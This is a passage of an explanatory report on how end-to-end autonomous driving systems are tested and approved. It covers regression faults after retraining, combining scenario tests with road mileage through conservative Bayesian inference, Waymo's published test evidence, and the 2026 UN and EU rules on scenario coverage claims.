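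A rule about what should not matter can't catch every fault. An ADS that hits both the red car and the blue one satisfies the rule. So does one that ignores traffic and always slows down at that spot, which is why the last rule in the table is needed. Engineers must also allow for small random differences between runs and for the possibility that the model is reacting to a flaw in the edited image.

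The larger limitation is that somebody has to think of the change, such as removing the cones from a set of roadworks. Paired tests can show that a detail is harmless, but they provide no evidence about details nobody has varied.

### When retraining moves the failures

Each of these methods tests one version of a model. When a test reveals a failure, developers usually retrain the model, and the new version may fail somewhere else. *RiskBlend* (2026) defines a regression fault as a case that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong.

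Engineers can often limit the effects of a change in ordinary software. If they edit the parking code and nothing else uses it, they don't need to retest motorway merging. *Regression Testing Optimization for ROS-based Autonomous Systems* (2025) concludes that engineers can't assume changes are contained in this way in autonomous systems. In an end-to-end model, the same weights contribute to many behaviours. Training adjusts them to reduce the average error on the new data, which can change old behaviours unless developers add examples or constraints to protect them.

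*Reinforced Refinement with Self-Aware Expansion for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) gives an example from the CARLA simulator. It describes a method for improving a model on hard cases while limiting what the model forgets. The table shows success rates before and after the researchers applied the method to a version of TransFuser++.

| Skill | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Merging | 58.8% | 53.3% |
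| Overtaking | 57.8% | 61.3% |
| Emergency braking | 83.3% | 90.0% |
| Giving way | 40.0% | 50.0% |
| Traffic signs | 82.1% | 84.2% |
| **Average** | **64.4%** | **67.8%** |

The average improved while merging got worse. The benchmark has only 220 routes, so some of these changes may be due to chance, but other studies report the same problem. In *MindDrive* (2025), training a model for longer than the best setting cut its success rate from 55.1% to 45.1%, which its developers attribute to forgetting. In *LaWanle* (2026), a model trained on examples of recovery after a push off course got better at such recoveries, but its score fell slightly on turns that it drove by itself in another simulator.

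A lower failure total can hide new failures. Suppose the old version fails 50 of 1,000 scenarios and the new version fails 40. The update may have fixed 10 failures and caused none, or it may have fixed 45 and caused 35 among the 950 scenarios that the old version passed. Developers can tell which happened only by comparing the two versions' results scenario by scenario.

Practitioners rated the question of how to reuse safety evidence across updates at 3.80 out of 5. Some kinds of evidence survive much better than others:

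| Evidence | After an update |
|---|---|
| Scenario categories, pass criteria and metamorphic rules | Still usable |
| Exposures | Usable unless they depend on how the ADS drives |
| Validation of the simulator | Mostly usable, but the new model may respond to flaws that the old one ignored |
| Settings for importance sampling | Usable, but they may concentrate on the old model's failures |
| Details shown to be harmless in paired tests | Need checking again |
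| Passed tests | Need repeating |

Developers can repeat simulated tests fairly quickly. With 1,000 simulators, 150,000 runs of 30 seconds each take 75 minutes. If developers draw 3,000 scenarios at random from those the old version passed, and the new version passes them all, they can be 95% confident that the new version fails fewer than 1 in 1,000 of the scenarios the old one passed. Track tests take far longer to repeat.

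Developers can also search for regressions directly. *Constrained Co-evolutionary Metamorphic Differential Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (2025) presents CoCoMagic, which runs two versions of a system on pairs of scenarios and looks for changes between the scenarios that make one version break a metamorphic rule more than the other. Practitioners at a carmaker thought it could support their regression testing. *Bug2Scenario* (2026) turns a known failure into a family of related scenarios. Engineers can rerun the family after an update to see whether the update fixed the cause or only taught the model to pass the original case.

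This distinction matters because developers increasingly train on the failures they find. *RefineDrive* (2026), for example, collects the collisions and road departures that a model produces on its training scenarios, corrects the planned paths and trains the model on the corrections. This is a sensible way to improve a model, but it makes later passes on those scenarios weaker evidence, as with ROSE-Drive's revised version on Fail2Drive. Developers therefore need a separate random sample used only for testing. If they fix the failures it reveals and test on it again, the sample gradually becomes part of the training, and they have to draw a new one.

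## Can scenario results and road mileage be combined into one estimate?

Combining scenario results with road mileage could offset some of the weaknesses of each, because scenario tests can cover rare dangers before release and road driving includes situations that nobody listed.

### What each kind of evidence can find

In *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025) treat road driving as a random sample of scenarios. They compare it with an equal number of tests split evenly across the categories in a catalogue, and conclude that neither method always finds more faults. Suppose a developer has 100 categories and can run 10,000 tests, and the ADS has one fault, which affects 2% of cases in one kind of situation.

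| Where the fault is | Chance that 100 tests per category find it | Chance that 10,000 random encounters find it |
|---|---|---|
| Listed category, 1 in 10,000 encounters | 87% | 2% |
| Listed category, 1 in 5 encounters | 87% | Almost 100% |
| Unlisted situation, 1 in 1,000 encounters | 0% | 18% |

With 150,000 random encounters, the chance in the last row rises to 95%. More tests of the listed categories leave it at zero.

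Finding more faults doesn't necessarily make a system much safer. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM software systems in which over 60% of the faults each caused a failure about once in 5,000 years of operation. A search for unusual failures may find many such faults, whereas random driving tends to reveal the faults that cause failures more often first.

Unlisted situations can also account for most of the crash rate. Suppose a developer's tests show that the listed categories contribute 0.05 crashes per million miles, while *r*, the crash rate from unlisted situations, is 1.2, as in the earlier fleet-log example. The total is 1.25, of which 96% comes from untested situations. Making the ADS ten times safer in every listed category would reduce the total only to 1.205.

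By the rule of three, the fleet would have to drive 60 million miles without a crash in an unlisted situation to show from mileage that *r* is below 0.05. Passing more tests in the listed categories doesn't reduce the miles required.

### Starting from a limited claim

Bayesian statistics can include what the developer learned before road testing, which the rule of three leaves out. The assessor starts with a prior, which describes how probable each possible crash rate seems from that earlier evidence, and updates it as the miles accumulate. But few people could justify a prior covering every possible rate, and when there are few or no crashes, the result depends heavily on which prior they choose.

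Conservative Bayesian inference requires much less from the assessor. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applies a version to automated vehicles in which the assessor makes one main claim, that with probability *θ* the death rate is no higher than an engineering goal, *ε*. Many priors fit this claim, and the method uses whichever gives the least confidence in the system.

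Suppose the fleet drives *n* miles without a death, and the developer wants to show that the rate is below *p*. The least favourable prior then has just two possibilities. Either the rate is exactly *ε*, with probability *θ*, or it is just above *p*. A much more dangerous system would probably have had a fatal crash already, so the hardest one to rule out is only slightly too dangerous. Bayes' theorem gives:

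confidence = *θ*e^(−*εn*) ÷ [*θ*e^(−*εn*) + (1 − *θ*)e^(−*pn*)]

For 95% confidence, this rearranges to:

*n* = ln[19(1 − *θ*)/*θ*] ÷ (*p* − *ε*)

Suppose *p* is the 2013 human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and *ε* is a hundredth of that. If the developer can justify a prior of 90%, the logarithm is ln(19 × 0.1/0.9), or 0.747, and the fleet needs to drive 69 million miles without a death, compared with 275 million miles under the classical requirement.

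#### If the catalogue is flawed

That saving depends on the 90% being justified. Suppose the figure rests on scenario tests, and the assessor thinks the scenario catalogue might be so incomplete that passing it is no evidence of meeting the goal. A cautious assessor would then apply the 90% only to the case where the catalogue is sound.

| Chance that the catalogue is flawed | Prior that remains | Miles needed without a death |
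|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 69 million |
| 10% | 81% | 138 million |
| 20% | 72% | 185 million |
| 45% | 49.5% | 275 million |
| 89% | 10% | 476 million |

A 10% doubt about the catalogue doubles the required distance, and a 45% doubt removes the whole saving. If the developer starts with 90% confidence when only 10% was justified, 69 million miles without a death support only 19% confidence instead of 95%. Driving those miles may not expose the mistake, because a system exactly as deadly as human drivers has a 47% chance of completing them without a death.

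Zhao, Salako and colleagues base their strong prior mainly on a backup system, rather than a scenario catalogue. The backup is simple enough to verify by conventional methods, such as one that brings the car to a safe stop without using machine learning. An end-to-end model with no independent backup lacks that support. Its developer would have to justify the prior mostly from tests, although the claim is about the total death rate, including deaths in situations the tests left out.

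#### Deaths, updates and poor records

With the same 90% prior, one death raises the requirement from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion. The classical method would require only about 435 million miles after one death. The difference arises because the prior allows a system that meets the goal to have a death rate as low as 10⁻¹⁵ per mile. A death would be nearly impossible in such a system, so it counts heavily against the claim that the goal was met. Nobody can measure this minimum rate, but assuming one a thousand times higher would lower the requirement to about 0.9 billion miles.

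After a software update, the assessor must also judge how confident they are that the new version is no worse than the old one. If the old version drove 69 million miles without a death and this confidence is 99%, the new version needs another 19 million miles. If the confidence is 80%, the new version needs about 170 million, which is more than the old version needed. Confidence of 99% would be hard to justify after retraining an end-to-end model.

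The records also have to distinguish between types of failure. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a monitor that can either brake unnecessarily or fail to brake when it should. If the log records that the monitor failed but not how, even an assessor who tries to use the data cautiously may reach a dangerously optimistic conclusion. They also describe a scheme for staged deployment, in which assessors first gain enough confidence in a small fleet to allow a limited period of driving, and each safe period justifies a longer one. This limits the harm from a bad prior, because fewer people are exposed while the evidence is weak.

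### Do scenario results predict the road record?

The most direct test would be to predict a software version's crash rate before release and compare the prediction with the version's later rate on the road. None of the studies described here makes that comparison for a driverless fleet, so there is little direct evidence. Most of it comes from Waymo, which has published several parts separately.

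In *Waymo simulated driving behavior in reconstructed fatal crashes*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues reconstructed 72 of the fatal crashes that occurred in Chandler, Arizona, from 2008 to 2017. They then ran 91 simulations, each replacing one human driver with Waymo's software.

| Role taken by Waymo's software | Simulations | Collision avoided | Less severe | Unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver who started the conflict | 52 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
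| Driver who had to respond | 39 | 82% | 10% | 8% |

In all the unchanged cases, another vehicle hit the car from behind. The results are good evidence that the software wouldn't have repeated these drivers' mistakes. But every case began with a human failure, so the sample can't include crashes that only an ADS would cause. The researchers also reconstructed the events from police reports, and they warn that simulating each crash only once doesn't show how much the outcome might vary.

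Waymo's collision-avoidance programme is much larger. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes more than 13,000 scenarios used before driverless service began in San Francisco and central Phoenix. In each one, another road user does something surprising. The software met the requirement to do at least as well as a model of an attentive, unimpaired driver at avoiding both collisions and serious injuries in each of 35 scenario groups.

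The programme doesn't predict a crash rate, because the scenarios have no exposure weights. Waymo also explains that the model driver is given the same behaviour as the ADS up to the start of the conflict. A system that often gets into conflicts could therefore pass if it handles them well.

The researchers checked the catalogue against 419 simulated collisions from road testing, which showed what might have happened if the test driver hadn't taken over while the ADS was responding to another road user. The catalogue didn't cover 106 of them (25%), including 46 in which vehicles left parking spaces or driveways in new ways. The team added the missing scenarios and regards the catalogue as converging on a representative set. That may be right, but to show convergence, Waymo would need to publish the share missing from a second, fresh sample.

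Before each launch, Waymo also checks the simulator by repeating about 70 scenarios on a test track with the same software. The simulator must produce at least as many collisions as the track tests. For safety, the track tests use only soft targets, such as pedestrian and cyclist mannequins, so they provide little evidence about simulated cut-ins by trucks.

Kusano and colleagues rely on a separate evaluation of the perception software to show that different versions of an object lead to equivalent results. They don't test every appearance of every object, which they say could require hundreds to thousands of times as many scenarios. Their approach is reasonable for a system whose perception component engineers can evaluate separately. The developer of an end-to-end model would need another argument, such as paired tests that change only the object's appearance.

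#### Predicted and observed rates

*Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes "simulated deployments", which Waymo uses before release to estimate how often its software would have crashed if it had driven in a particular ODD without a person. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) lists real collisions alongside those predicted by simulating what would have happened if the test driver hadn't intervened. Real outcomes can't confirm the predicted collisions, because the test driver took over each time.

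The later road record is consistent with the encouraging test results. Waymo reports an 82% reduction in injury crashes, or 841 fewer than human drivers would have had, which implies about 185 injury crashes in 270 million miles. However, the results agree only in direction, because the tests produced no numerical prediction to check against the road record. The tests and the miles also involved different software versions and cities.

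Injury crashes are common enough to allow a better test. At the same rate, a version that drove 20 million miles would have about 14, so a prediction of seven would look doubtful. Waymo could also make predictions by crash type. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises a study of 56.7 million Waymo miles that divided crashes into eleven types and found the largest reduction in crashes between vehicles at intersections. Outsiders can calculate such rates only for operators that publish their mileage. For other operators, researchers can compare the mix of crash types but not how often crashes happen.

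A developer can also check the simulator against road data by comparing the rates of events more common than crashes. In an invented example by Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, an ADS has 17 near misses in 500 road scenarios (3.4%) and 45 in 2,000 comparable simulations (2.25%). The developer wants 95% confidence that the two rates are within 2 percentage points of each other, but the data support only 83% confidence. After engineers improve the simulator, it produces 58 near misses in 2,000 runs and meets the 95% requirement.

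Another 50,000 runs then put the simulated rate at 2.8%, with a margin of about 0.15 points, but the road rate could still be 2 points higher or lower. The researchers add that the two rates may match even when the failures differ, and that a small road sample will usually contain no crashes. *Sim2Val* has a similar limit, because it estimated the closest distance to another vehicle rather than a crash rate. By pairing real and simulated scenes at intersections, it made that estimate as precise with 138 real scenes as ordinary sampling would with 807.

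Waymo keeps its evidence separate, using twelve release criteria that each have their own role (Waymo, 2025). *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) describes the release decision as an assessment of the remaining risk. Separate criteria make it harder for a good average to hide a weak area, but they don't give outsiders a single prediction to check.

### Reading a surprise on the road

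When an ADS fails on the road in a way its tests didn't predict, engineers can use the failure to find out which part of the argument was wrong. They first need to check that the failure was unexpected. If the tests predicted 0.2 cut-in crashes per million miles, the developer should expect two in 10 million miles, but eight would be a surprise. If the fleet met four times as many cut-ins as expected, the exposure estimate was wrong and the crash probability per cut-in may still be right.

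For a real surprise, engineers can work through these steps with the exact software version that failed:

1. Sort the event into the catalogue as it stood beforehand. If no specific category fits, a category was missing.
2. If one fits, rerun the event in the simulator with the recorded speeds and distances. If the ADS fails there too, the tests had missed those parameter values.
3. If it passes, feed the recorded sensor data to the software. If it makes the same mistake, add details from the recording to the simulated scene, such as the low sun or the trailer's colour. If the ADS now fails, the scenario description had left out an input that matters.
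4. If it still passes with the right details in place, the simulator is probably reproducing them badly.

The last two are hard to tell apart, because engineers may not have thought of the detail that matters. If the recorded data don't reproduce the mistake either, the cause may be a hardware fault or a difference in timing.

| Diagnosis | Assumption it weakens | Earlier results to doubt |
|---|---|---|
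| Missing category | The categories are exhaustive | The estimate of *r* |
| Untested parameter value | Tested points represent their neighbours | Results in that category |
| Unmodelled input | The parameters include everything the system responds to | Every category where that input can occur |
| Simulator error | The simulator matches reality | Every simulated test affected by the error |

A missing category is the easiest of these to fix, but it may not be the usual cause. Liu and colleagues cite a study in which over 90% of automated-vehicle crashes involved no unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. Most driving is ordinary too, so this doesn't show that ordinary conditions are especially risky. A scene that looked ordinary to the person writing the crash report may also have contained something unusual for the network.

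An unexpected incident matters even if nobody is hurt, because it can lower an assessor's justified prior. Waymo's cars hit nothing when they entered the Highway 101 closure, so in the formula the drive would only add miles without a death. Yet similar incidents had already occurred in May, so a missing scenario category was unlikely to be the explanation. If such an incident cut the prior from 90% to 50%, the distance needed would rise from 69 million miles to 273 million.

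## What do regulators require a coverage claim to show?

An approval authority has to decide whether to allow a fleet on the road before the fleet has driven 69 million or 275 million miles, so it has to judge the manufacturer's argument, including any claim that the tests cover the ODD. On 24 June 2026, the UN forum that harmonises vehicle regulations adopted the first worldwide rules for making that judgment. They are two texts with the same technical requirements, UN Regulation 185 and Global Technical Regulation (GTR) 26.

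### Adopted in June, not yet in force

Regulation 185 belongs to a 1958 agreement under which one country's authority examines a vehicle type and the other countries accept its approval. The United Nations (2026) formally notified the member countries of the regulation on 30 July 2026. It counts as adopted unless more than one-fifth of them object within six months, and it enters into force on the day of adoption. A country that objects, or gives notice that it won't apply the regulation from that day, isn't bound by it.

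The six months run until the end of January 2027, so in early December 2026 the regulation is still legally a draft. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* predicted that it would enter into force in about a month, which was too early. The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) gives January 2027, which is right unless enough countries object to block it.

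GTR 26 falls under a 1998 agreement that includes the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. The session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) lists twelve parties in favour, including China, the EU, Japan and the United States. Albania, Azerbaijan and Tunisia abstained. A GTR doesn't bind manufacturers by itself. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), each country should start the process of bringing some or all of it into national law, and gives written notice if it decides it can't do so.

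### What the manufacturer has to provide

Under the new rules, manufacturers need an audited safety management system, credible test tools and a safety case. They must also record safety-relevant data, and monitor and report on their vehicles after deployment. UN News describes the standard as driving at least as well as a competent human. UN Regulation 157 uses driver models to express the same benchmark. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a co-chair of the drafting group told the forum that the rules rely more on manufacturers' duties than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria.

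The coverage requirements are part of the safety case. Foretellix, which sells software for measuring coverage, quotes them in *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage*.

| Subject | What the manufacturer must show |
|---|---|
| Identifying scenarios | How it finds and generates nominal, critical and failure situations, using data, expert knowledge and random methods |
| Selecting scenarios | How the selection covers reasonably foreseeable situations, including those that need a fallback response, and explores the parameter space |
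| Measuring coverage | The method, metrics and targets behind its claim of reasonable coverage of the ODD and its boundaries |
| Combining results | That virtual, track and real-world tests together cover enough to support the safety case |

Nominal situations are ordinary driving. In a critical situation, the ADS must act promptly to avoid a crash or make it less severe. In a failure situation, a fault such as a broken sensor compromises the ADS's ability to drive. Assessors check whether the tests' coverage, consistency and relevance make them suitable evidence. Manufacturers can measure coverage by the scenarios they test and by the driving skills the ADS demonstrates.

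None of these provisions gives a number. The manufacturer proposes a metric and a target, and the assessor decides whether they are reasonable. The details of the metric can change the score. De Gelder and colleagues' score for the highD recordings, for example, depended on the minimum number of examples they required for each pairing. A manufacturer could truthfully report the score from whichever minimum made it higher, so an assessor needs to ask how the manufacturer chose the minimum.

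Definitions also affect the result. In May 2026, the organisation Sentient Futures proposed that the rules count animals as road users. The draft already listed animal behaviours in as much detail as those of pedestrians and cyclists, but some experts asked whether an ADS would then have to respond to insects, and the experts postponed the decision.

The paragraphs Foretellix quotes from the regulation don't support its further claim that miles driven are not evidence. One of them counts real-world test results towards combined coverage. The paragraphs do exclude a safety case that reports distance driven without any measure of coverage. A million miles of road tests can contribute if the manufacturer sorts them into scenarios and shows which parts of the ODD they reached.

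A combined coverage figure can obscure where the evidence came from. Suppose a manufacturer divides its ODD into 200 combinations of road, weather and traffic situation. Simulation covers 190 of them and road tests cover 8 of the other 10, so combined coverage is 99%. But if track and road tests together reach only 70 combinations, the ADS has driven with real sensor data in 35% of them. An assessor of an end-to-end model should ask for both figures, because every result in the other 65% depends on simulated images. The requirement for credible test tools helps, and ISO/PAS 34506 now offers a way to qualify a simulator, but a qualified simulator may still render a polished tanker inaccurately.

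### Guidance on what counts as coverage

A separate guidance document will explain how to apply the rules. The May 2026 draft, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), gives explanations and examples on subjects such as defining an ODD, structuring a safety case and judging whether a simulation is credible, but adds no obligations.

The European Commission proposed an explanation of the paragraph on combined coverage in April. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), it would let assessors judge coverage by four items and the way they depend on one another:

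- the operational environment
- the system's driving skills
- the categories of scenario
- compliance with the rules of the road

A footnote adds that no single item can robustly document coverage. For example, a test programme might score 100% on each item by including rain at night, giving way to pedestrians, left turns and every relevant traffic rule. It could still contain no left turn on a rainy night with a pedestrian crossing. Only a measure that combines the items would reveal the gap, but 20 environments, 15 skills and 50 scenario categories make 15,000 combinations even without traffic rules.

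The Commission's list resembles the kinds of coverage researchers measure, with traffic rules added. It doesn't include parameter ranges, which the regulation addresses under scenario selection. Light and weather belong to the operational environment, so an assessor could use that item to ask about low sun, but the other car's paint doesn't clearly fit under any item.

The guidance will probably arrive after the regulation takes effect. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) gives March 2027 as the possible adoption date. Some countries had wanted it sooner, but others feared that a new timetable would disrupt their national procedures. The rules may also change. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the drafting group has requested authority to prepare amendments to both texts, and that safety cases and in-service monitoring are on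 the agenda for its meeting in The Hague on 7–11 December.

### The EU's listed scenarios

The EU's rules for fully automated vehicles, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), cover vehicles that operate in a predefined area, on a fixed route between hubs or as automated valet parking. The assessment "relies heavily on the traffic scenarios" relevant to each use. Manufacturers must also explain how they selected nominal, critical and failure scenarios, so UN Regulation 185 isn't the first to require such an explanation. The UN regulation stands out for explicitly requiring coverage metrics and targets.

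The EU's definition of critical scenarios includes heavy rain and low sun glaring into cameras, so a catalogue that describes only vehicle motion would leave out conditions the regulation names. The definition also includes unexpected conditions with an exceptionally low probability, which are much harder to list.

The regulation defines unreasonable risk as an overall risk higher than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations within the operational design domain (ODD). Applying this definition requires comparing rates, which the PEGASUS partners gave up trying to do from scenario results.

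*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* amended these rules in March 2026 and added a detailed list of seven groups of scenarios for valet parking. The manufacturer selects those relevant to its ODD, and the approval authority sets the pass criteria. The authority can also demand scenarios that aren't on the list, provided they belong to the ODD.

One test uses the "smallest relevant object", which the regulation defines as the smallest vulnerable road user that the system can detect and react to. The manufacturer specifies this object. Testers place it in the car's path at up to eight kinds of location, such as behind a curve or near the top of a ramp. The car must stop, then continue once they remove the object. Read literally, the definition gives a system with weaker detection a larger test object, unless the authority disputes the manufacturer's specification.

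The eight locations also vary the geometry but not the object's appearance. An end-to-end model might stop for the test dummy in all eight places and still miss a person in a dark coat beside a dark wall. The authority can add that case, but only if someone there thinks of it.

A list is easier to defend for valet parking than for a robotaxi, partly because the amendment limits the cars to 30 km/h. It also requires them to avoid colliding with anything in, crossing or cutting into their path in the direction of travel. A car that reacts in half a second and brakes at 6 m/s² needs about 10 metres to stop from 30 km/h, but only 2 metres from 10 km/h. A manufacturer that doubts its list can therefore lower the speed to reduce the harm from situations it forgot, which is less of an option for a robotaxi on a fast road.

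### When the system is end-to-end

The UN provisions on coverage and the EU rules apply in the same way to a modular stack and an end-to-end model, but an assessor learns less about an end-to-end model from the EU paperwork. On the EU application form, applicants outline the software architecture, for example with a block diagram, and give an overview of its connections. For a modular stack, the diagram shows where the detector passes its object list to the planner, and the assessor can ask for test results at that point. For an end-to-end model, the diagram might show a single network between the cameras and the planned path.

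That makes the choice of scenarios more important and harder to check. Without separate detector results, the assessor needs other evidence that the vehicles in the tests represent the rest, such as paired tests that change only the vehicle.

Some neural network errors also fit poorly into the division between nominal, critical and failure situations. When an ADS brakes for a shadow on an empty motorway, the situation is nominal until the car brakes, and no component has broken. The manufacturer must test nominal situations too, but it has no particular reason to test one with that shadow.

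Under the broad wording, assessors could still treat a set of tests as unsuitable if it varies speeds and gaps but uses one paint colour throughout. They could also ask for results on a random sample of recorded traffic that the developer never used for training. But the provisions that Foretellix quotes don't explicitly require either kind of evidence, so whether an assessor asks for it depends largely on what they know about neural networks.

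In 2024, the UN forum adopted considerations on AI in vehicles. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary, *Considerations on Artificial Intelligence in the context of road vehicles* (2024), software updates shouldn't significantly change certified functions without renewed certification. This raises a further difficulty for end-to-end models, because engineers have to repeat their tests after retraining to find out whether the change was significant.

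### Who sets the target?

OICA and CLEPA, which represent carmakers and their suppliers, argue that the UN rules combine a high level of safety with flexibility for innovation. Their members stand to gain from flexible rules, but there are also good technical reasons for not setting a required coverage percentage. Manufacturers could reach any target by using broader scenario categories, and a valet-parking system and a city robotaxi need different lists of scenarios. Researchers also haven't agreed on a measure. *From Research to Practice* leaves open how to set coverage targets, and *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* describes work in the field as fragmented, without a unified approach to validation.

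China's mandatory national standard for automated driving systems was awaiting approval in June 2026. *联合国自动驾驶全球技术法规正式获批发布 我国牵头制定并同步推进强制性国标* (刘, 2026) reports that it covers the core of the GTR and adds uniform test scenarios to the combination of test methods used internationally. According to Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026), it will also contain more detailed requirements for Level 3 and Level 4 systems.

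Uniform scenarios set the same minimum for every manufacturer and let an authority compare systems directly. But developers can also train on them, which makes a pass weaker evidence of how a system will behave in situations outside the set. A public list of scenarios seems most useful alongside tests the manufacturer hasn't seen.

Without a common target, much depends on the authority that grants the approval. Switzerland asked whether the draft regulation's competence requirements also applied to authorities that receive an approval from abroad, and the British representative replied that they applied only to the granting authority. If that authority accepts a weak metric, other countries may admit the vehicle without examining the metric themselves.

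### Uncertainty after approval

In *A Laboratory on the Road* (2026), Magnus Eriksson, a researcher at Lund University, studies the EU's 2022 regulation and criticises more than the choice of metric. He accepts that an automated driving system's behaviour on real roads can't be fully inspected or verified in a laboratory. He says regulators responded by restricting the operational design domain, testing the behaviour of the whole system, and relying more on road tests and surveillance after release. He concludes that the approval process never resolves the uncertainty, so testing continues after deployment with the public as its subjects.

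His analysis concerns the EU regulation, but the argument applies at least as strongly to Regulation 185, whose drafters deliberately gave monitoring more weight than fixed tests. The argument is also hard to dispute as a description, since some uncertainty will remain at approval under any rules.

Defenders of the rules can reply that a manufacturer that must record and report incidents is more likely to find a missing scenario than one that stops looking after approval. This depends on what the manufacturer has to report. The draft guidance includes thresholds for "critical occurrences", which could exclude relevant events that fall below them, as triggered recordings in fleet logs do. A manufacturer should therefore also check a random sample of uneventful driving.

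The EU's small-series scheme also limits registrations of a vehicle type to 1,500 per year, and the 2026 amendment makes unlimited numbers possible only for valet parking. If 1,500 robotaxis each drove 50,000 miles in a year, they would cover 75 million miles. At the US rates that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have about 58 reported injuries over that distance, enough for a useful comparison, but fewer than one death. The limit therefore reduces the number of people exposed while evidence on injuries accumulates, but it also delays evidence on deaths.
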